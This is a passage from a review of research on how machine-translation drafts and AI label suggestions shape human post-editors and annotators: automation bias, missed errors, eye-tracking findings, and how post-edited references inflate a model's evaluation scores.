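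The brief cannot easily explain all the other results. The editors of the Chinese–English news had a full post-editing brief and still produced the largest gap in vocabulary. That comparison also differs from the rest in language and subject, so it doesn't show that the brief makes no difference. Farrell's students are better evidence, because he gave them no post-editing guidelines and asked for a text as good as a human translation for publication, and they still favoured the draft's phrases.

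*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports a similar result for writing in one language. Participants edited a language model's text to match their personal style and also wrote text without help. Their edited text remained closer in style to the model's text than to what people wrote unaided. It also resembled other participants' edited text more than their own unaided writing. Because participants were trying to make the text sound like themselves, an instruction to preserve the draft is unlikely to explain the result.

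This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that the students kept the machine's wording to save effort. Farrell told them that the task was urgent and that he wanted to compare how long the two methods took. Post-editing took them 20 to 23 minutes on average, compared with 38 to 39 for translating from scratch. Priming and saving effort would produce the same finished text, so only a record of the work itself, such as the translator's gaze and keystrokes, might distinguish them.

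*Ci sono* is also good Italian. Half of the students' own translations of "there are" used it, so a reader loses little when an editor leaves it in. Readers also don't consistently prefer translations from scratch. Toral cites a survey of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada in which 49% preferred a post-edited version of a library text and 42% preferred the translation from scratch. Repetition may matter more in a novel or an advertisement, and Farrell advises against the ISO recommendation for texts of that kind.

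Someone has to judge each passage to separate harmless wording from mistakes. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compare the source, the draft and the post-edit sentence by sentence and weight each error by its severity. An acceptable phrase that could be better gets 0, a minor error 1, a major error 5, and an error that makes the content completely false 25. A client who asks for few changes might accept any number of phrases scored 0, but would be unlikely to want the editor to leave in an error scored 25.

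### Mistakes that editors leave in

Some of the machine wording that editors keep is plainly wrong. Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, examined 713 segments of eBay product descriptions, about 15,000 words. A Microsoft system had translated them from English into Portuguese, one person had post-edited the result, and a second had corrected it again. A "bias error" was a machine error that the first editor accepted and the second fixed.

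In one description, a product that "reduces eye fatigue and neck pain" came out as reducing throat pain, and the editor let it stand. Picinini and Ueffing counted 270 such errors, or 18 per 1,000 words. By their own rule of thumb, a high-quality translation has no more than two errors of any kind per 1,000 words. The most frequent types were these:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation with no clear cause | 56 |
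| Wrong sense of a word with several meanings | 54 |
| Unclear which words a modifier applies to | 22 |
| Missing words | 16 |
| Words left in English | 15 |
| Wrong technical term | 14 |
| Phrase or idiom translated word by word | 14 |

An example of the modifier problem is "veteran musicians, DJs and public speakers", where the Portuguese made only the musicians veterans.

Picinini and Ueffing tried to exclude segments that the editor had skipped or rushed. They charted how much the editor changed over each run of 30 segments, found a stretch with very few changes, and confirmed that the editing there was incomplete. They describe bias as a "conscious decision" to accept wrong output, but readers can't tell from a finished text whether the editor made such a decision. The editor may not have known the right term, or may have missed the error while reading. A person translating from scratch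 could get some of the same terms wrong.

The count also doesn't measure undercorrection, because Picinini and Ueffing don't report how many machine errors the editor fixed. Keeping 270 errors would be dreadful if the draft had 300, but fairly good if it had 3,000. The figure comes from one editor working with an older kind of translation system. When the researchers ran the 22 segments with modifier errors through a newer neural system, it got ten of them right.

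*Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) reports both the errors that editors fixed and the ones they missed. Twenty students in Spain edited ChatGPT translations of a 127-word German news item about inflation.

| What the students did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 37 |
| Left a machine error in | 23 |
| Replaced a machine error with a different error | 7 |
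| Changed correct text into an error | 28 |
| Changed correct text into other correct text | 37 |

The students left 23 of the 67 recorded errors in the drafts uncorrected, an undercorrection rate of 34%. The final texts contained 58 errors, 23 from the machine drafts and 35 from the students' own wording. Someone who counted the errors in the final translations without consulting the drafts might have blamed automation bias for all 58. More suspicion of the machine would not obviously have helped, since the students had already changed 65 correct passages.

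They were worst at catching tense errors, fixing three and leaving nine. Many of these involved choosing between two Spanish past tenses. Either can sound natural in an isolated sentence, but the right choice depends on the dates in the article. They did better with terminology, fixing ten errors and leaving seven. This difference fits the idea that people stop editing once a sentence seems acceptable. But the group's German was at a lower intermediate level, so some of them may have checked the source and misunderstood it.

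All 132 cases came from 12 of the students. The other eight had no recorded cases, not even a corrected error, so either their drafts were free of errors or the coding missed what they did. The 34% is therefore a rough figure for 12 learners and one short text. Still, these students and Picinini and Ueffing's editor show that people sometimes approve machine mistakes that another reader can find. Experiments with a control group are needed to measure how often they would have made the same mistakes without a draft.

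### Why old post-edits make better systems look worse

Developers often score a translation system by comparing its output with a reference, a human translation that they treat as correct. A company with years of post-edited text has a ready supply of references. Developers also train systems on post-edits, and according to *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024), they treat the post-edits simply as new references and the machine drafts as a by-product. But when Berger and colleagues trained a system on post-edits alone, it also became more likely to produce the original machine drafts, even though it had not been trained on them.

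If the post-edit of the instruction about the code is the reference, the new system gets a TER of 0.57 for a good translation. Lower is better, so the old system would score better, at 0.43, for repeating the clumsy draft that the editor had to correct.

Dhaipule and colleagues found a case of this at Amazon. They trained several versions of the newer model on the English–Hindi post-edits and tested them on 5,000 other segments. For each segment, another language model checked seven aspects of quality, including accuracy, style and terminology. The researchers also scored the output against post-edits using TER, multiplied by 100, and BLEU, which rewards word sequences shared with the reference.

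| Version of the model | Change in segments passing all seven checks | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.4 | 51.6 |
| Trained to imitate post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| BAPO-Down | +7.4 points | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| StalePO | +14.9 points | 36.4 | 53.5 |

StalePO, the researchers' proposed method, learns from the difference between drafts and post-edits without imitating the post-edits. Imitating them raised BLEU by 8.4 points but barely improved quality. StalePO improved quality the most but had the lowest BLEU of the versions tested. One reason for the low BLEU is that StalePO wrote the English word "enter" in Hindi script, as the style guide required, where the post-edits used a formal Hindi word.

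The quality scores come mainly from a language model, but professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. The penalty may still be partly justified, because StalePO's pass rate for accuracy fell by 5.4 points, or 3.5 according to the translators, and a score based on a reference might reflect some of that drop. The rankings also partly agree, since BAPO-Down beat the untrained model on both quality and BLEU.

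Scoring against reference translations can penalise better translations even when no machine draft is involved. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, built a program that rewrote stilted machine translations as more natural text. Human judges preferred the results, but BLEU scores fell on test sets where the reference was a translation of the original source text. Presumably those references were a little stilted themselves. Using a post-edit as the reference adds a further problem, because its wording favours the system that wrote the draft. Labels that people make by reviewing a model's suggestions can inflate that model's score in the same way. A company that compares two systems using post-edits of the older one's output could reject the better system.

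## What translators do while they post-edit

Researchers time translators, log their keystrokes and mouse movements, and track their eye movements to find out whether a translator checked a sentence against the source.

### What the recordings measure

Researchers usually divide post-editing effort into time, edits and thought. Time and edits are easy to record. A keystroke log records changes that a comparison of the draft and final version doesn't show. If an editor's only changes are from "may" to "must" and back to "may", the translation edit rate (TER) between the two versions is zero, but the log contains both changes.

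Researchers have to infer what translators are thinking while they post-edit. The book chapter *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* reports that most eye-tracking studies of post-editing measure fixations, when the eye rests on one spot. These studies assume that people look at a word for as long as they are processing it. Early researchers instead had translators think aloud, which reveals more about their reasons. But people can't report thoughts they are unaware of, and one of these researchers, Krings, found that people worked about 30% faster when they did not have to talk.

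None of these methods directly measures belief or trust. An editor who looks at the word "may" for three seconds might be checking it against the source, searching for a better word, or thinking about something unrelated. If the editor approves a sentence quickly, they might trust the system, or they might have read the sentence and correctly judged that it was fine.

Laboratory conditions can also change how translators work. According to the chapter, researchers running an eye-tracking study in Brazil chose encyclopedia articles on Paraguay and Bolivia so that participants would already know the subject and not need to look things up in a web browser, which would have caused problems for the recording software. This choice also removed most of the need for research, which is one of the main ways an editor catches a wrong term.

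### Faster work and often better translations

In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) compared post-editing with translation from scratch. They hired 48 people who described themselves as professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. The participants translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, on subjects such as the 1896 Olympics and schizophrenia. Each translated some sentences from scratch and others with a draft from Google Translate, which they could edit or delete. The researchers randomly assigned sentences to the two conditions. Crowd workers then compared the translations of each sentence in pairs and chose the better one.

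Post-editing was faster and produced higher-ranked translations in all three languages, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The drafts came from Google Translate in March 2012, and Green and colleagues considered its output far below the work of skilled translators. So a draft can help even when it is much worse than what the editor could write alone. The rankings are limited, though, because choosing the better of two sentences doesn't measure how many serious mistakes remain, and the judges were not professional translators.

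In the activity logs, people translating from scratch paused to read, typed for a while, then paused again to revise. Those given a draft didn't work in these phases. They typed and clicked less and paused for more of the total time. Green and colleagues call post-editing "a more passive activity", at least as measured by keyboard and mouse. The logs can't distinguish a translator who pauses to compare two sentences carefully from one whose mind has wandered.

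Green and colleagues also report that the drafts primed the translators, though the translators still came up with new wording. One of their examples shows both in the same sentence. The French draft translated "train of thought" word by word, with *train*. The editor replaced this with *fil* ("thread") and corrected a singular pronoun and verb, but kept the rest of the draft's sentence structure. Keeping the structure also saved typing, so we can't tell from this example whether the editor was primed or was saving effort.

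Daems (2016), in *A translation robot for each translator?*, used eye-tracking, keystroke logs and surveys to study students and professionals translating general texts from English into Dutch. Post-editing was again faster than translating from scratch, and overall quality was about the same. Post-edited texts conveyed the meaning of the source somewhat better, while translations from scratch were written in better Dutch.

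This average doesn't fit well with the expectation that a draft mainly adds mistranslations. Translators also misunderstand sentences when working alone, and a draft can correct a misreading as well as cause one. But the average doesn't show how many of the draft's own errors remained after editing.

Results from industry are mixed. Green and colleagues cite a trial at the software company Autodesk in which post-editing cut translation time by 74% on average and lowered the error rate. At Tilde, a language technology company, post-editing also saved time, but every translator made more errors. Neither company reported whether its results were statistically significant.

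### Reading the draft before the source

Post-editors look at the draft more than at the source. Daems found this in her eye-tracking data, and several earlier studies found that people spend less time on the source when post-editing than when translating from scratch. Some of that difference is expected, because someone translating from scratch has only the source to work from. It becomes a problem when editors look at the source too little to notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

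In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested whether showing the source first would help. Twenty translation students at the University of Geneva edited DeepL's French or Italian translation of a 540-word English news article. For half the article, the screen showed the source sentence and students had to click to see the draft; for the other half, the order was reversed. Translation professors had marked 52 errors in the French draft and 42 in the Italian.

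| | Source shown first | Draft shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Time before opening the other text | 4.2 seconds | 57.8 seconds |
| Machine errors corrected | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Optional changes per 100 words | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Total time per word | 6.6 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

When students started with the draft, they spent almost a minute on each segment before looking at the source, though reading the draft would take only a few seconds. Screen recordings showed that before opening the source, most students had begun researching or editing, and some had finished the segment. Until they opened the source, they could find only errors that were noticeable from the French or Italian text alone.

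Yet the students corrected about 50% of the errors whether or not they saw the source first. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.7 to 7.3 percentage points, so showing the source first could still have a modest benefit. Students who saw the source first did change slightly more of the wording that the professors had considered acceptable, a statistically significant difference.

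Perhaps this is because a student who reads a sentence for four seconds has no translation of their own to compare with the draft. The students may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise some errors, whatever the order. The experiment had no group translating from scratch, so it can't show how many errors the students missed because of the draft. Only one professor marked the errors in each language, and another might have marked fewer.

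Looking things up could also expose errors. In Daems's experiment, people consulted fewer dictionaries, search engines and other resources while post-editing than while translating from scratch, but spent about as much time in them. Longer research did not generally produce better translations, so time spent checking is a poor measure of how well someone checks. Longer research did improve post-edited multi-word expressions, though translators also spent a lot of time looking up expressions they had no reason to check.

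### Whether a worse draft leads to a worse translation

If post-editors corrected every error, a bad draft would take longer to edit but the final text would be just as good. Researchers can test this more directly by giving editors drafts of different quality than by comparing post-editing with translation from scratch, because only the quality of the draft varies.

In 2016, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, reported an experiment of this kind with nine professional translators and four English news texts. They built nine English–Spanish systems by repeatedly halving the training data. These were phrase-based systems, an older technology that assembled translations from short stretches of text. Every translator edited every sentence once, with drafts from all nine systems mixed together. The researchers scored each final sentence out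 of 100 and counted those below 95 as failures. Three of the nine systems show the pattern:

| System, ranked by draft quality | Sentences used for training | BLEU score of drafts | Final sentences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 14.7 million | 30.4 | 11% |
| Sixth | 459,000 | 27.9 | 7% |
| Worst | 57,000 | 24.9 | 24% |

The worst system's drafts led to the worst final texts, in which nearly a quarter of sentences failed. The best final texts came from the sixth-best system, and no other pair of systems differed significantly. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn conclude that worse machine output led to worse translations, but their data support this only for a particularly bad system, not as a steady trend across all nine. The effect on speed was clearer. Translators spent about 0.16 seconds less per word for each extra BLEU point.

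In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues repeated the test with neural systems, which had replaced phrase-based ones in most translation companies. Fifteen professionals worked from English into Czech on 99 segments of news, legal, financial and technical text. They edited drafts from 13 systems and some human translations, without knowing which were human, and received some segments untranslated. Another 17 professionals then revised the results and scored the severity of any remaining errors.

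This time the researchers found no significant relationship between a system's BLEU score and the errors left after post-editing. The average error severity was 0.51 per segment, with 0.61 for text translated from scratch and 0.28 for text edited from the best system's drafts. Reviewers gave that system's unedited output 0.83, so post-editors seem to have removed about two-thirds of the problems, and the final text compared well with unaided work. But post-editing did not save much time. Translating from scratch was not significantly slower, at 6.0 seconds per word against an average of 5.7 across all types of input.

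Several features of the experiment would make a small effect hard to detect. Most of the systems were similar in quality, and only one person edited each system's version of each document, so differences between people add noise. The reviewers were also correcting an existing text. If they overlooked the same fluent mistakes as the post-editors, the scores didn't count those mistakes.

Who does the editing may matter as much as the draft. Minder and colleagues compared two groups editing French translations of English research abstracts about language technology. One group consisted of 16 researchers in that field. The other had four people from translation and linguistics, including students and teachers, whom the researchers call "translators" for short. The drafts came from three neural systems. For 24 abstracts that both groups had edited, the researchers classified what happened to each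 passage:

| What the editors did | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed a machine error but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left a machine error untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Changed correct text into an error | 33 | 26 |

The experts left 19% of the machine errors untouched, and the translators left 37%. On a scale where an error-free text scores 100, the drafts averaged 62, the translators' final texts 78 and the experts' 87. The weakest system's drafts also led to weaker final texts from the translators, but not from the experts.

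A plausible explanation is that the experts knew the correct terms without the draft. The researchers had encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers, so many presumably also knew what the text was meant to say. This makes the comparison unfair to the translators, and one careless person could affect the result in a group of four. Still, the comparison suggests that a wrong draft has more influence on someone who would have struggled with the same term alone.

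All of these experiments used dedicated translation systems, and the systems from 2016 and 2021 are now outdated. The experiments don't establish how draft quality affects the final text when a large language model writes the draft. Subject knowledge could matter more if better systems mostly leave errors that a reader cannot spot from the wording alone.

### Translators also follow the source

In *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, Litwin (2025) reported an anchoring effect in about 70% of 94 student translations. However, the students translated a tourist text about Rhodes from English into Polish without a machine draft, and the supposed anchor was the wording of the English source.

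The English text for visitors, itself translated from Greek, contained the phrase "one can determine the ruins" of a church, which is odd because "determine" suggests calculating rather than seeing. Litwin checked whether each Polish version kept the ruins as something a visitor perceives, as in "you can see the ruins", or made them the subject, as in "the ruins stand opposite the palace". Sixty-six students kept the ruins as something perceived. Sixty-six, not all of them the same students, kept the order of the English sentence.

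Translators are supposed to follow the source, so keeping its structure is weak evidence of bias. "You can see the ruins" is also natural in a text for tourists. To measure the influence of the English wording, Litwin would have needed a second group with a differently worded source. The students also finished the work at home and could have consulted one another. Litwin says the task was not a controlled experiment.

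Forty-five students kept both features and seven kept neither, about as expected if the two choices were unrelated. So the data don't suggest that some students were generally more prone to follow the source than others. The study is still a reason for caution when interpreting post-edited text, because a translator whose sentence closely follows the source may have taken its structure from the source, the machine draft, or both.

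### Experience, trust and attitudes

In Daems's study, students and professionals produced texts of similar overall quality, though professionals made fewer errors of meaning. Students looked at the target text more often when post-editing than when translating from scratch, while professionals' gaze stayed much the same. The professionals were often more positive about post-editing than the students.

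Training in post-editing doesn't guarantee better texts either. Two of Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's nine translators had professional post-editing certificates. They changed the drafts least and had two of the three highest rates of failed sentences. The differences in quality between translators were not statistically significant, so this could be chance. Their training may also have taught them to keep as much of the draft as possible.

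Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, asked whether translators' attitudes toward machine translation and post-editing predict their results. Eleven professional translators with less than five years' experience rated their views of both from 1 to 7. Over two weeks they each post-edited 13 English legal texts into Spanish, about 120,000 words in total. A reviewer scored each translation for accuracy and fluency.

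| Attitude before the work | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fluency | Correlation with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts post-editing to help deliver a project | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Sees machine translation as a threat to the profession | −0.58 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| Likes post-editing | −0.31 | −0.21 | 0.43 |

In Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien's study, translators with more trust in machine translation produced more accurate work. This may be because the raw machine output was good, scoring 3.48 out of 4 for accuracy, so keeping it was usually right. Distrustful translators might have lost marks by replacing sound sentences. The study did not measure undercorrection and overcorrection separately, so it cannot show whether trust also led people to miss more errors, as would be expected with automation bias.

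The study can't establish that perceptions "influence" quality, as its title says, because nobody changed the translators' attitudes or had them translate from scratch. Good translators may have less reason to feel threatened by a machine. The statistical tests also appear to treat each translator's 13 texts as independent, although each person answered the questionnaire only once. The strongest correlations would be notable even with 11 data points, but the weaker ones could easily be due to chance. The translators who liked post-editing worked faster but scored lower for accuracy and fluency, so positive attitudes did not consistently go with better work.

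Translators' opinions of a tool may also differ from its measured effects. The eye-tracking chapter describes an experiment in which all 24 translators were more efficient when post-editing, yet they said they preferred translating from scratch. In *QE4PE* (2025), which tested highlighting possible errors in drafts, professionals' perceptions also differed from measured quality gains. Preferring to translate from scratch could still be reasonable, because a faster method doesn't necessarily make the job better for the person doing it. Daems's participants considered machine translation useful but found translating from scratch more rewarding.

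## Experiments comparing people with and without suggestions

A translator who keeps the machine's word might have chosen the same word without seeing the suggestion. To find out how often this happens, researchers randomly choose which people see a suggestion and which don't. With enough people, the two groups should be about equally skilled, careful and well disposed towards machines. Suppose 30% of the people without a suggestion label a comment "hopeful", compared with 70% of those who saw "hopeful" suggested. Apart from chance, the suggestion must have caused the 40-point difference.

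This shows that the suggestion influenced people, but not that it made their labels worse. Sensible people can disagree about whether a comment is hopeful. The second group may have followed the machine against their better judgement, or the suggestion may have drawn their attention to something they would have overlooked. Researchers can count errors only if they know the right answer, and many tasks don't have one.

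In some experiments, each person works both with and without suggestions, on different material. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but researchers have to rotate the material so that the suggestions don't always come with the easier texts.

### Labels that move towards the model's

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used a task with no single right answer. They recruited 410 annotators online to read excerpts from group conversations and tick the themes that applied. The main set of 200 excerpts came from discussions in New York about Covid vaccines and had 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000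 annotations in total.

One group worked without suggestions. The other three saw labels from GPT-4 as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as options already highlighted on the form. Each annotator worked in only one condition.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
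| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

A majority of annotators chose fewer than half of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and more than four-fifths with them. All five annotators agreed on a GPT-4 label almost five times as often when the form highlighted it as when they had no suggestions. That extra agreement is weak evidence of quality, because all five had seen the same labels.

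The format made little difference to what a majority chose, with a spread of six percentage points across the three formats. It mattered more at the stricter thresholds, where the spread was nine or ten points, and all five people agreed most often when the labels were already highlighted. But even the list headed "Suggested tags", which didn't mention AI, had a large effect. This is some evidence that people don't have to be told a suggestion comes from a machine to follow it, as anchoring would predict, although these annotators may have guessed where the tags came from.

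Schroeder and colleagues expected the suggestions to save time, but they did not. The groups with longer times in the table also had to rate the suggestions for every excerpt, so those times don't show that suggestions slow people down. Annotators with suggestions felt that they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but they did no better or worse than the others on test questions hidden among the excerpts. Nearly everyone in a trial run had agreed on those questions, so they could reveal inattention but not a shift in judgement on the harder excerpts.

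The shift could change what a researcher concludes from the data. Annotators working alone found only four excerpts in which a speaker had based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions in front of them, annotators found 19, and it tied for second. (The appendix has GPT-4 applying this label only 12 times, so either one of the counts is wrong or the suggestions also led people to use the label where GPT-4 had not.)

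The experiment doesn't show which count is closer to the truth. Community workers in New York had written the list of themes and labelled quotes from the conversations, but Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided annotators as their standard. Comparing both groups' labels with the community workers' labels might have shown whether GPT-4's suggestions moved people away from the intended meaning of the themes or towards it.

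### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones. A common measure is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the human reference also contains, and recall is the share of the reference's labels that the model found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts and people apply it to 10, with five in common. Precision is 5/20, recall is 5/10, and F1 is 0.33. Now suppose the model's labels stay the same, but people see them as suggestions and apply the label to 20 excerpts, including 15 of the model's 20. Precision and recall are both 15/20, so F1 is 0.75.

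Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with a weighted version of F1. They scored GPT-4's labels against those of the unaided annotators, then against those of annotators who had seen them as a list. These are five of the 20 labels, with the average for all of them:

| Label | Scored against unaided annotators | Scored against annotators who saw GPT-4's labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
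| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Did not vaccinate | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Trust, Rapport, & Relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Health Education & Support | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The increase of 0.56 for "Health Education & Support" is the largest for either model. The average score for the other model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen its own suggestions. Scores tended to rise most for labels on which people and the model had disagreed most at the start, partly because those scores had the most room to rise.

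The lower score may be inaccurate. Annotators in the trial run had only low or moderate agreement with each other, so some of their disagreement with GPT-4 may have come from their own inconsistency. But the higher score isn't a reliable measure of the model's quality, because the model helped produce the answers used to mark it. Post-edited translations favour the system that wrote the draft for the same reason. Measuring how well a model labels text therefore requires at least a sample that people have labelled without seeing its output.

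Labels influenced by one model's suggestions may also make other models look more accurate than they are. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either did with the unaided annotators, with an average F1 of 0.62. If people move towards GPT-4's labels, they probably move towards some of Llama's as well.

### Earlier studies of label suggestions

Suggestions can also improve labels. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, randomly divided 21 social science students into three groups of seven. The students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against Covid, or had nothing to do with them. One group saw no suggestions, and another saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The third group's model also learned from each student's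 own answers in the second half of the study.

To measure accuracy, the researchers mixed in 60 of the tweets labelled by experts. Students gave the experts' label 71% of the time without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with the updating model. However, the two models' suggestions for these tweets were 97% and 94% correct, respectively, presumably because the model had learned from the same set of 200. A student who accepted every suggestion would have been more accurate than either group. Students with the fixed model must have rejected correct suggestions on at least 6% of these tweets, and could have accepted wrong ones on at most 3%.

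The model was right on only 68% of the tweets it had not been trained on. Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of suggestions in the first half of the study and 72% in the second, which Beck, Lee and colleagues took as a sign that the students "remain critical". The students may have remained critical, but a stable acceptance rate doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected were correct or incorrect. The researchers also removed the data of one student who had accepted almost everything at less than a second per tweet. This made sense for building a dataset, but it leaves the clearest case of automation bias out of the results.

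Beck, Lee and colleagues wrote that previous studies had reported no measurable bias among expert annotators. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found that four experts in international policy chose labels much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. The experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, and each worked on one interview with suggestions and another without. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when the labels are identical. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview.

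Unlike Schroeder's annotators, these experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The extra speed didn't always come with more agreement. One expert went from 87 words a minute to 330, but their agreement with GPT-4 only rose from 0.60 to 0.62. Another sped up only from 110 to 130, but their agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.69. These individual figures are only suggestive, because there were just four experts and they labelled different interviews in each condition. The study's very small *p*-value also overstates the certainty, because it treats hundreds of paragraphs as separate observations even though the same four people labelled them all.

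The experts had drawn up the list of topics in an earlier stage of the same study. Two of them started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics and mostly merged or deleted entries rather than adding their own, which left 12. The other two started from nothing and produced 27. All four then met and agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics missing from GPT-4's list, among them policing and surveillance. A reviewer who only edited GPT-4's list would have had no prompt to add them.

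### Checking figures that have a right answer

The 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, who drew on survey research about dependent verification, had a known answer for every item. (This is not the Beck who led the tweet study.) The 2,784 participants, recruited online, each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. For example, the screen might give a company's indirect emissions for 2020 "according to the AI" and ask if the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves, so they could copy the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables.

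They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The other half only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the other half.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

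Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four wrong and three right, in random order. Only these seven counted towards the results. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can compare ways of presenting them but can't show how many errors people would have made alone.

#### Requiring a correct value

People who had to supply the correct value made fewer corrections than those who only had to mark errors. In the raw figures, they let more wrong suggestions through but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%.

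It may seem odd that accuracy could rise while people missed more errors. With *u* for undercorrection and *o* for overcorrection, accuracy on the last seven items is

accuracy = [3 × (1 − *o*) + 4 × (1 − *u*)] / 7.

Accuracy can rise by two percentage points even if *u* also rises by two, as long as *o* falls by about seven. The extra work apparently discouraged people from making both necessary and needless corrections. In a regression that also controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, the requirement still reduced corrections and overcorrection, but accuracy did not differ.

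The abstract is more negative. It says that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but doesn't mention that overcorrection fell or that accuracy was no lower. The finding still matters for AI drafts, where rejecting a sentence usually means rewriting it, especially when a missed error does far more harm than a needless change. As a remedy, researchers have also tested asking for written justification, which changes the effort involved in a different way.

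#### Early mistakes and bonuses

People did not become more careful with the other seven suggestions after seeing three wrong ones at the start, or less careful after seeing three right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each item afresh. A simpler possibility is that participants who missed the first three errors had no way of knowing the system was unreliable, because they apparently got no feedback. They had also just worked through one right and one wrong example in the tutorial. A reviewer who finds out at work that a draft contained a serious mistake might react differently.

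The bonus had no clear effect either, although people in this experiment had something to check, unlike in most anchoring experiments. The incentive was weak, since someone with an average chance of reaching the top 10% could expect to gain only 7.5 pence for ten tables that took nearly a minute each. The researchers also point out that money can't help people who are already doing their best at something they don't understand.

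#### Errors that people could not recognise

The type of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied between groups.

| What was on the screen | Share of people who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| A wrong figure with a slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A figure taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |
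| A correct figure for BlackBerry that seemed to break the rules | 21% |

People could spot a wrong digit by comparing the screen with the table. To spot the third type of error, they had to understand the instructions at the bottom of every screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes. People did worse on these items than the 50% they would have got right by guessing. They had a definite but mistaken idea of which figures were correct, so they accepted wrong ones and, in BlackBerry's case, rejected a correct one.

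A group without suggestions would have helped show whether the suggestion caused the error. People who misunderstood the rules might have copied the same wrong number from the table on their own, in which case the suggestion did little harm.

People who spent longer on the task were not reliably more accurate. In the raw data, they were no more accurate than others, and people spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). In the regression, people who took more time missed fewer errors but also changed more correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher overall.

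### Do people who like AI miss more errors?

A week before the task, some of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, but the more sceptical participants rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues had these attitude scores for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants, or 44%, because too few people returned for the second part and they had to recruit others. They also couldn't assign attitudes at random. People who like AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read instructions, and the regression could adjust only for differences the researchers had recorded. In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless call attitudes "the strongest predictor of performance, surpassing demographic factors". The results don't include a test of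 that comparison, and performance also differed significantly by sex, age and ethnicity.

The mix of suggestions also favoured sceptics. Four of the seven were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. A hypothetical sceptic who misses 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones would be right 70% of the time on Beck's seven items. An enthusiast who misses 45% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones would be right 66% of the time. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the sceptic would still score 70%, but the enthusiast would score 77.5%.

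This may be why Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien, whose translators worked from good drafts, found the opposite. An employer who chose sceptical reviewers because of Beck's result might get fewer missed errors but a worse text overall. That trade-off could make sense for drug doses but not for product descriptions.

### Suggestions that steer writers even when rejected

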